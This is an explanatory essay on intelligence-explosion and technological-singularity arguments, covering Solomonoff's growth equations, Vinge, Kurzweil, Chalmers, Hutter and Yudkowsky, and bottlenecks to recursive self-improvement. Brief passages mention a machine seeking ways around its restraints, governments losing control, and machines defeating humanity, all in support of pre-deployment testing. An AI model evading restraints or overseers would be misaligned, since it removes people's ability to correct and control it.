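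The equations also show what happens if the software comes early or late. On Solomonoff's figures, software ready in 2005 would have needed machines costing about $310,000 each, so $10 million would have bought very few of them (*R* = 0.0032), and the infinity point would have come in 2032. Getting the software twenty years sooner brings the date forward by only four years. If the software instead arrives in 2045, each machine costs about $310, *R* is 3.2, and the infinity point follows within three years, near the end of 2047. The rise is much more sudden when the software is late because the hardware is already cheap.

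### A hundredfold instead of infinity

Solomonoff didn't believe that a research community could become infinite. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. It had fallen so far because of radically new technologies, namely vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technologies to reduce it by several more factors of ten, but admitted that beyond those there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

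Sandberg makes the same point about physics, where the equations of gravity also produce infinities at the limits of where they apply, but people still use them within those limits. A growth model can likewise describe the present well and fail later, so the infinity alone is a poor reason to reject it.

Several researchers fitted human population growth with a curve of the form N = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date *T*. Solomonoff's *c* follows nearly the same curve as it gets large. Sandberg reports that various authors considered the population fit good, but that population has departed from the curve since 1970. A forecast made by extending the curve a few years before then would have been wrong, despite the long historical record supporting it.

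Rather than infinite growth, Solomonoff claimed that growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years was "very likely". That growth would bring milestone G, and it requires much less than an endless fall in costs. Suppose computing stops getting cheaper sometime after 2025, while spending continues at $10 million a year and machines never wear out.

| Total fall in cost after the start | Size of community when the fall stops | Years from the start to a hundredfold community |
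|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.4 | 104 |
| 100 times | 10.7 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 times | 34 | 11.3 |

Solomonoff's claim comes out almost exactly right with a further fall of 1,000 times, even though the equations have broken down, but it is wrong by most of a century if the fall is only ten times. The results also depend on how quickly machines wear out. If they last just five years, the community never grows a hundredfold in the first two cases, because its owners soon need all their new machines to replace old ones.

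Solomonoff's caution about infinity was sensible, but the hundredfold claim still depends on costs falling by a factor of 1,000 in less than 11 years. He expected a fall of that size to take the forty years before 2025.

To illustrate what a community a hundred times larger would mean, Solomonoff asked readers to imagine the previous century's inventions and discoveries all arriving in a single year. His list included relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers. He hoped intelligent machines would help people cope by explaining each new technology and predicting its effects on society. But a published prediction changes what people do, so publishing it may make it false. There may also be several predictions that would each come true if published, one in which many people get hurt and another in which nobody does. Solomonoff suggested giving the machine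 ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or letting a person choose.

### Two afterthoughts

Solomonoff added two corrections when it was too late to change the paper. The first was that a machine with the capacity of a human brain might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had said. At ten times the price, ten thousand machines would cost $1 billion in 2025. The same $10 million a year would then give *R* = 0.01, and the wait would be about 21 years instead of 11.

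The other correction was that he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least as much and perhaps by much more. Two scientists working separately get about twice as much done as one. They get far more done if they communicate very well, but speech conveys little information, and neither has much access to the other's unspoken ideas. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. If this means that a thousand machines' worth of computing can do the research of ten thousand scientists, the two corrections cancel and the wait is again about 11 years.

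Good had made the same point about speech in 1962. It is plausible, but neither of them had measured the effect, and there is a reason to expect the opposite when the researchers are copies. Ten thousand duplicates of one trained machine know the same things, so they may well try the same ideas. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, says that researchers who don't share information waste time searching the same ground, as happens when several people invent the same thing at about the same time. He therefore wanted free software licences and patent reform to speed up technological progress. Copies in close contact could avoid repeating each other by dividing up the work, but they would still lack the different backgrounds that lead people to different ideas.

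### What the equations take for granted

The model assumes steady progress in hardware, with no lower limit on the cost of computing. It also assumes that this progress speeds up as soon as the community grows. When *c* is 100, the cost of computing has to halve about every fifteen days. Designers might have ideas that quickly, but the model leaves out the time needed to build factories and make chips.

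It also assumes that **research output is proportional to computing power**. A hundred times as many artificial researchers would do a hundred times as much research, without delays from waiting for experiments or colleagues' results. Solomonoff's second afterthought shows that he believed the true relation was more favourable to machines than strict proportionality.

Finally, ***A* is a constant**, so research never gets harder. A community of a given size takes as long to achieve the hundredth halving of cost as the first. If each halving needs more work than the last, growth is slower, and if the work increases fast enough, there is no infinity point.

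The model also makes smaller simplifications. The human part of the community never grows, and spending doesn't rise when the investment starts to pay off, though investors would be expected to put in more money at that point. As Sandberg points out, the model also covers just one technological community. It leaves out the wider economy, whose growth could speed the process up and whose shortages could slow it down.

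### Forty years later

Solomonoff's predicted price for 2025, $10,000, was roughly right, apparently because two large errors cancelled. Özkural takes the processing speed of a human brain to be 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. By 2025, a graphics card costing a few thousand dollars could reach about that speed, at least in the simpler kinds of arithmetic.

But hardware improved much faster than he expected. Özkural cites a finding by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues that the energy efficiency of computing doubles about every 1.5 years. Efficiency isn't the same as price, but if prices halved every 1.5 to 2 years, a machine that cost $3,000 in 2025 would have cost between $3 billion and $300 billion in 1985. Solomonoff estimated $10 million, and his first afterthought raised that to at most $100 million, so he greatly underestimated the initial cost too. This comparison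 depends on the 100 teraflops, which is itself a guess about how the brain works.

The milestones didn't arrive in the order Solomonoff expected. Language models now read almost any English text and use it to answer questions, which is very close to milestone D, but they do so without a general theory of problem solving, milestone B. He was wrong to treat B as the bottleneck for D, but right that a machine would have to learn English instead of being programmed with it.

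Özkural argues that B had been reached, and identifies it with Solomonoff's theory of induction together with Levin search, which tries all possible programs and gives more time to the shorter ones. But both date from before 1985, when Solomonoff still placed B up to fifty years in the future. Levin search is also impractically slow on its own. Özkural notes that if the solution is a program about 400 bits long, the search takes on the order of 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long as running the program.

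Reusing earlier solutions saves a great deal of time. In Özkural's own experiment, a system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds when it learned from each one, compared with 7,150 seconds when it didn't. It found a program for the fourth power of a number by using its squaring program twice. This is good evidence for one part of what Solomonoff wanted, but it is far from a theory that a machine could use to do science.

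Özkural also counts milestone C as reached, because Solomonoff proposed Alpha, a design for a self-improving system, in 2002. But milestone C requires a working machine. Hall (2007) wrote in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had consistently failed for half a century.

In 2011 Özkural forecast when the conditions for the infinity point would be in place. He estimated that the brain performs about 5 teraflops per watt and that the graphics processors of the time performed about 6 gigaflops per watt, roughly 800 times fewer. Nvidia projected that efficiency would improve by 85 per cent a year, which would close the gap by 2023. At Koomey's slower rate, it would close by 2026. After that, people could simulate human brains using less energy than a human brain uses, even if every other approach to AI had failed. Both dates have now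 come, but nobody has a working simulation of a whole human brain, so efficient hardware would not have been enough.

It is harder to say whether anyone has reached milestone E. Forethought reports high scores on science questions, which meet part of Solomonoff's description, but research also involves choosing the questions and noticing when an answer is wrong.

His equations offer a rough check. Suppose machines at the level of E had been available for $10,000 each at the start of 2025. Spending $1 billion a year on them would make *R* equal to 10 and put the infinity point about 19 months later, in the summer of 2026. AI companies spend many times that amount on computers. The real research community is much larger than ten thousand people, which lowers *R*, but spending has outgrown Solomonoff's $10 million by far more. Computing is not a thousand times cheaper than it was in 2025, so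 either the machines can't yet replace whole researchers, or at least one of the assumptions about hardware, output and difficulty is wrong.

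## What "technological singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value. Solomonoff's infinity point is a singularity in this sense. But most people who write about a technological singularity don't mean an infinity, and they disagree about how to define the term.

### From an obituary to a forecast

The word comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and people's way of life were changing ever faster. These changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they were used to.

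This is Ulam's summary, and he doesn't say whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft in haste. The sentence containing "singularity" comes right after von Neumann's remark that people might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines.

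"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it approaches neither a single value nor infinity. By contrast, the size of the community grows without limit as Solomonoff's infinity point approaches. The technical meaning would suit the idea that nobody can predict what comes next, but Ulam may have used the phrase just because he liked it.

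Vernor Vinge connected the word with machines. He first used it in print in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity.
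- People could become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could improve the human brain.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge therefore expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

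It isn't obvious what would count as success. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If test scores were enough, combining people with computers would have succeeded before he wrote the essay, so he must have meant something more.

### Ever shorter time scales

Vinge based his argument for runaway progress on a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A greater-than-human intelligence could run these tests much faster than people can. Vinge saw no reason why it wouldn't also create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

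The comparison with evolution supports one large increase in speed, but it doesn't show that more will follow. Even if each step is shorter than the last, an endless series of steps may never finish. Solomonoff's doublings finish in a finite time because each takes half as long as the one before. But if the first step takes ten years, the second a half of those ten years, the third a third of them, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the first ten thousand steps take about 98 years and the series never finishes. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, a singularity in the mathematical sense requires growth to compound infinitely many times in a finite period.

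Vinge described the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which doesn't require anything to become infinite. He noted that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they couldn't imagine.

Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. This would look like a golden age, but progress would end. His later *Talk for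 USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios.

### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider audience in 2005 with *The Singularity is Near*, which defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He argues that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring something like twenty thousand years of technological advance rather than one hundred. The arithmetic works if the rate of progress doubles about every nine and a half years.

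Kurzweil also expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and to merge with human minds. But in his argument, the acceleration begins long before that, with ordinary people inventing things.

Kurzweil places us near the "knee" of the exponential curve, where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical. An exponential curve has no such point, and where the knee seems to be depends on the years plotted. It appears in the 1940s on a plot of 1900 to 1950 and in the 1990s on a plot of 1900 to 2000. The choice of data also affects such plots, and the computer scientist Hutter (2012) passes on Jürgen Schmidhuber's warning about this in *Can Intelligence Explode?*.

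### Three claims with one name

Chalmers cites a classification by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that separates three schools, associated with Good, Kurzweil and Vinge. Their main claims are:

- **Intelligence explosion:** machines design better machines, and their ability quickly rises far above the human level.
- **General acceleration:** technology as a whole improves faster and faster.
- **Prediction failure:** there is a point in the future beyond which people can't make useful forecasts.

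Technology can accelerate without an intelligence explosion. Hutter quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the farming economy doubled every 900 years and the industrial economy every fifteen, even though factory owners had the same kind of brains as farmers. An explosion could also happen with little general acceleration, at least for a while. For example, a company's machines might become vastly better at designing machines while medicines still needed years of trials and power stations took years to build.

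An intelligence explosion needn't make the future unpredictable. Chalmers suggests that if people build machines that value scientific progress, and these build successors that value it too, we can expect a great deal of scientific progress. We could predict this without knowing what the discoveries would be, just as a weak chess player can predict that he will lose to a champion without knowing the moves. Prediction can also fail without intelligent machines. Ulam writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

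General acceleration and prediction failure are different ideas, and they are hard to combine. Kurzweil could put dates on his forecasts only because he thought progress was predictable. If the price of computing halves every two years, for example, it will fall to a thirty-second of its present level in ten. Prediction can also fail without acceleration, as it does for the weather a few months ahead.

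Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. This is the most useful meaning for discussing Good's argument, but evidence for the other two claims isn't automatically evidence for an intelligence explosion. A graph of falling computer prices, for example, is evidence that one technology is accelerating, but it doesn't show that machines can design better machines.

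### As intelligent as its builders

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) sets a much lower standard, defining the technological singularity as the point at which a species can build a system as intelligent as itself. It notes that some optimistic researchers expected this around 2030.

Reaching that point doesn't imply an explosion. If people learned to scan a brain and simulate it perfectly, they would have a system as intelligent as a person, which satisfies the definition. But Chalmers points out that past a certain level, emulating brains better doesn't make them more intelligent, since a more exact copy of an average person is still average. If the simulated people can only make more copies, intelligence stays at the human level.

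An explosion might still follow if the simulations ran very fast or helped researchers find a method they could improve, but that claim needs its own evidence. The definition also relies heavily on the word "build", because parents already produce children about as intelligent as themselves.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers starts with human-level machines and gives each step towards superintelligence a separate defence. He uses AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each line of his argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning roughly that nothing stops the process:

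1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These periods are outer limits, so they don't rule out an earlier date, although Prinz (2013) takes them to mean that AI++ won't arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

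**Human-level AI.** Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This second argument uses evolution better than Good's argument from lizards does, because it doesn't assume that engineers will find things hard or easy in the same order that evolution did.

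Some philosophers object that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything or being conscious. Chalmers replies that for this argument he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. A machine that produces superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it has an inner life. A more serious objection is that human thought depends on something no machine can reproduce, which, if true, would defeat the premise. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this but doesn't consider the question settled.

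**From AI to AI+.** This premise depends on people producing AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, which has worked well so far.

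For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor δ times as intelligent as itself. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ. If δ is 1.1 and AI++ has to be 100 times as intelligent as a person, 49 generations are enough. The thesis has to hold only for those generations and only for one type of machine.

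The thesis fails if each gain is smaller than the last, a difficulty that Good's argument also faces. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but replies that a fairly small difference in design ability can have large effects. His example is that Turing could design a computer, while an average person couldn't. This is suggestive, but it compares only two people and doesn't show that the same thing would happen 49 times in a row. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible.

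### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war could do this, and so could a ban, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest. He doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity, because his conclusion would then be only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. If machines can't design better machines, that inability isn't a defeater, and his argument fails.

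It isn't always clear whether a machine lacks an ability or is prevented from using it. For example, a machine might know how to build a better one but need chips that cost more than the world can afford. Chalmers admits that resource limits could count as either. The classification makes little difference to the logic, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the argument as a forecast, because the conclusion is compatible with chips staying too expensive for centuries.

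Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, since people may decide not to build such machines, or the machines may decide not to build successors. Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely obstacle but doesn't think it very likely. Vinge thought prevention was hopeless because every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. When Chalmers discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't try to stop the research, for the same reason.

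Competition makes it difficult for one country to impose a ban alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement between countries. The argument also depends on each country expecting to control what it builds. A government that expected to lose control of the machine would have much less reason to want it first.

### Dogs, thresholds and limits

A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk on the argument. Chalmers's paper defines them, but only by assuming that some measure of intelligence can compare people with machines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists this measurement problem among computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections.

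Chalmers replies that the argument can replace intelligence with another ability that improves itself, such as programming, if that ability is linked to something people care about, such as science. If better programmers can always write still better programmers, programming ability will explode, and science will too if it depends on programming. But the link needs evidence in each case. Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness, and a machine could become a superb programmer but remain bad at making peace.

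*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also reports Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Vinge had used almost the same example in 1993, when he called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The example is a good objection to confusing speed with intelligence, but not to an intelligence explosion. Speed alone could also matter a great deal, since a person thinking a thousand times faster would get through a year's thought in less than nine hours.

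Walsh also objects that there is nothing special about the human level, so we have no reason to expect a sudden change there. Chalmers's argument depends on whether a system can build something better than itself, not on the human level being special, and he allows that a machine well below human intelligence might be able to do this. He starts with people because they are the clearest example of a system that might.

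The laws of physics almost certainly rule out infinite speed or infinite intelligence. Chalmers accepts this but thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped near the limit. He gives an example in which a distant limit might matter little. Suppose a machine takes two years of its own time to design one that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and each successor does the same. Without physical limits, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If physical limits end the speed-up after ten doublings, when machines are 2.6 times as intelligent as the first, each further generation takes only 17 hours. At that rate, machines reach ten times the original intelligence in another eleven days.

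The calculation assumes that every generation gains 10 per cent and that faster designers can also build and test things faster. Those assumptions are much more doubtful than the claim that systems could surpass the human level.

### What would have to explode?

Hutter largely agrees with Chalmers but asks what it would mean for intelligence, rather than speed or numbers, to explode. He imagines a society of simulated people on computers that keep getting faster.

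If the extra computing power speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. A problem that took them a month still takes a month of their time. If the power is used to add more people instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. We could treat the whole society as one mind, as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant, but Hutter finds no clear link between how many people make a decision and how intelligent it is.

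The computers could also speed up people's thinking without speeding up their surroundings. People would then have longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from limited information.

At first, people outside could record the society and watch it in slow motion. Later they would fall too far behind, and the society might look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter therefore wonders in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the participants nor the onlookers can recognise one.

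Marcus Hutter prefers to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and Shane Legg had turned this definition into a score between 0 and 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Intelligence can't become infinite on this scale. Skill at noughts and crosses is also limited, since a machine that already plays perfectly won't improve by running a million times faster.

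Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computing, so programs can keep improving without reaching it. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and the best program scores 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. If we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity. The new scale creates a singularity, even though the programs play exactly as before. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible.

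Chalmers recognises the reverse problem, that a logarithmic scale could make an explosion disappear. He says the argument should use only scales that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. This only partly helps, because our intuitions come from comparing people and animals, and we have very few about systems far above the human level.

Hutter leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence may be so far below the maximum that people would experience the rise as an explosion, and he doubts that we are already close to the maximum. Small differences near the maximum might also matter a great deal, as split seconds do in a race.

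Hutter's distinction changes how to read Solomonoff. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion", but the 1985 equations describe a growing number of researchers, none of whom has to become cleverer. Hutter would call that an intelligence explosion only if the community as a whole became more intelligent. The difference may not matter much in practice. A million copies of a good chemist could invent medicines or poisons faster than people could check them, even if no copy was cleverer than the original.

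### Which claim a case for testing needs

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted tests partly to find out when people reach their own, weaker singularity. The phrase "as intelligent as itself" means little without a measure that applies to both the builders and the machine. They expected machines to match people in some abilities before others, so they wanted a set of tests instead of one pass mark. They also wanted tests that still work above the human level, where Turing's imitation game does not, and none of these aims depends on an intelligence explosion.

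The possibility of an explosion makes testing more urgent. If machines could go from slightly better than people to far better within weeks, people would want to test the first of them before using it to build its successor. A serious chance of this is enough to justify testing, and it hardly matters whether the machines' intelligence, speed or numbers would increase. Chalmers proposed testing new systems in simulated worlds. General acceleration adds much less to the case, because it shortens the time available for testing any new technology, including batteries, and gives no special reason to test cognitive systems.

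If people could predict nothing about machines past the singularity, that would count against testing, because they test a machine to infer how it will behave later. They would have to discard their test results along with their models. So anyone who argues for testing because of an intelligence explosion has to reject the strongest form of Vinge's claim. They don't have to predict what the machines will discover, but they do need some property they can measure beforehand, such as a tendency to follow instructions, to persist in the machine and its successors.

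## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The arguments of Good, Solomonoff and Chalmers work only if machines keep improving without slowing down too much. A better machine is a better designer, which should speed up the next redesign. But designers usually make the easy improvements first, so the next redesign is probably harder. Whether ability explodes depends on which effect is larger.

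Suppose the first redesign takes two years and every redesign doubles the machine's ability.

- **Each redesign takes half as long as the one before.** Unlimited redesigns fit into four years, as they did in Chalmers's example.
- **Each redesign takes two years.** Growth is exponential. Ten redesigns fit into twenty years, and ability rises 1,024 times.
- **Each redesign takes half as long again as the one before.** The first four take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, and the fifth doesn't fit into twenty years, so ability rises only 16 times. The machines keep improving, but they don't finish the tenth redesign until year 227.

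An explosion can happen even if machine design keeps getting harder. If each redesign is 1.5 times as hard as the one before, but each machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, then each redesign takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes two years, an unlimited number of them fit into eight years. A critic of Good therefore has to show that the difficulty rises faster than the designers improve.

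It would also be hard to tell early on which case we were in. The first redesign takes two years in all three cases. The second takes one, two or three years depending on the case, but luck could easily account for that difference.

### Solomonoff's equations with rising difficulty

Solomonoff assumed that hardware never gets harder to improve. We can test how much this assumption matters by adding a difficulty term to his second equation. Neither the term nor the results below come from his paper.

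As before, *c* is the size of the research community, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, *R* is the rate of spending, and *A* sets the starting speed of hardware progress. The equations become

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Acx^(−β)

The number β sets how quickly the difficulty rises. Setting β = 0 gives Solomonoff's original model. With β = 1, each doubling of *x* takes twice as much research as the one before, and with β = 2 it takes four times as much.

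Dividing as Solomonoff did gives dx/dc = Acx^(−β)/R. Integrating from the starting point, where *c* and *x* are both 1, gives

x^(1+β) = 1 + (1 + β)A(c² − 1)/(2R)

When *c* is large, *x* is therefore roughly proportional to c^(2/(1+β)). The community grows at a rate proportional to *x*, so its long-run growth depends on whether the exponent is above or below 1.

- **β below 1:** the power is above 1, and *c* still becomes infinite at a definite date.
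- **β equal to 1:** the growth equation becomes dc/dt = √(R² + AR(c² − 1)). For large *c* this is close to √(AR) times *c*, so growth is exponential at rate √(AR).
- **β above 1:** the power is below 1, and growth is slower than exponential. With β = 2, the community eventually grows like the cube of time.

The table uses *R* = 0.1, the rate in Solomonoff's example of spending $10 million a year.

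| β | Size of community after 11 years | Years to a hundredfold community | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 10.9 | Infinite after 11 years |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 20 | Infinite after 26 years |
| 1 | 3.8 | 36 | Doubles every 5.3 years |
| 2 | 3.1 | 81 | Grows like the cube of time |

With β = 1, the community is only 3.8 times its original size when the original model reaches infinity, less than the 4.3 times it would reach if computing kept halving in price every four years without help from machines. By year 11 the community is nearly four times its original size, but hardware is almost five times as hard to improve, so progress is slower than at the start.

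If difficulty rises moderately, growth still reaches the infinity point, but the community no longer grows a hundredfold in 11 years. Its size after 11 years is also a poor guide to the long run. A community that has grown 4.9 times by then reaches infinity fifteen years later, while one that has grown 3.1 times never even grows exponentially. Anyone measuring them in year 11 could easily attribute the difference to a wrong assumption about spending.

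β is almost certainly above zero in most industries. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that steady progress has needed ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Economists often express this as the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort brings once we allow for problems getting harder. In the equations above, the return is 1/β. If β is 2 and research effort grows by 10 per cent a year, *x* eventually grows by 5 per cent a year.

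### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the main question about Good's explosion is the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the returns are how much more thinking it can do as a result.

Like Turing, Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear pile, but he used figures from a real one. In Enrico Fermi's pile at the University of Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until Fermi's team shut it down. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of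 a second.

The speed of recursive self-improvement depends on how long each round takes as well as how much improvement it brings. A program that rewrites its own software could benefit almost at once, while one that needs better chips has to wait for somebody to build a factory. The feedback in Solomonoff's model would in practice be slow, because it comes through cheaper hardware.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes and gave each the best argument he could.

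- **Fizzle.** Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. Suppose a machine gains the base-10 logarithm of the work it invests. A thousand units of work bring a gain of 3, and investing that gain as well brings a total of 3.0013. Further reinvestment adds practically nothing.
- **Combustion.** The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially. Machines would join it gradually, and no single machine would do more than a tiny fraction of the work. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
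- **Explosion.** Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence didn't become vastly harder. And people have never been able to reinvest their inventions in larger or faster brains, as a machine could.

The evolutionary argument is the weakest part of the case, and Yudkowsky himself called his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". It may show that natural selection didn't run into steeply rising difficulty between apes and people, but it is weak evidence about the difficulty engineers or machines would face above the human level. The argument about reinvestment is much stronger. Economic history covers only a period when the designers' brains stayed the same, so it may be a poor guide to progress once those brains change.

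Fermi understood neutrons well enough to know that his pile was safe to start and to calculate in advance which layer of uranium would make it critical. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for a machine, but he hoped that people could at least judge whether returns would be far below or far above the critical level. He also noted that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas an intelligent machine may look for ways around its restraints.

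### Are the problems simply too hard?

The fizzle argument relies on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work doubles with every item added. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more items, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024.

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a version of this objection by the writer Ramez Naam. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

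This figure seems to be a mistake. The team built a machine twice as intelligent as itself, so by the same rule that machine should be able to build one √2 times as intelligent as the one the team built. This successor would be 2.83 times as intelligent as the team, and so more intelligent than the machine that built it. Naam's follow-up post uses the correct starting point, a designer of intelligence 1 that can build a designer of intelligence 2. The series then goes 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never reaches 4.

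This is a better argument, but its ceiling depends on every machine starting from scratch with the same time and equipment as its predecessor. If each machine can build on earlier work, the ceiling disappears and intelligence rises by about the same amount every year.

The essay also replies that complexity results are mostly about finding perfect answers in the worst case, and people rarely need perfect answers. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of an intractable problem. But by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Nathan Myhrvold had argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people. The essay points out that chess and Go are hard in exactly the sense he meant, and he admitted that computers play both better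 than anyone.

Complexity limits brains as much as machines. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not efficient solutions to the hardest problems.

These are good reasons to think that complexity won't keep machines at the human level, but they don't show that each improvement will be easy enough to sustain an explosion. The essay accepts that the steep growth in difficulty "will still kick in at some point". Machine design may or may not be like the cities problem, where a very good answer is easy to find. To judge that, we would have to look at how AI research has gone.

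### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers spend much of their computing power testing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If machines produce ideas a hundred times faster but the number of computers for testing them stays the same, most of the ideas have to wait.

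The same thing happens with any step that machines don't speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model writes so much code that human review has become the constraint. If writing code had taken 60 per cent of the time and reviewing it 40 per cent, instant writing would make the whole process only 2.5 times as fast.

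Improvement can also stall because machines are good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one stage but doesn't improve the other, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and while it lasts it might look just like the start of an explosion.

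**Data** could run short as well. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies can make their own training data in mathematics and programming. A model writes many problems and answers, and the company keeps the answers that pass a check. This works because checking an answer is easier than finding it. No such check exists for good judgment or for most of what people do at work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a rapid rise in "narrow" abilities, including the ability to improve algorithms, is more likely in the near term than a rise in all abilities at once.

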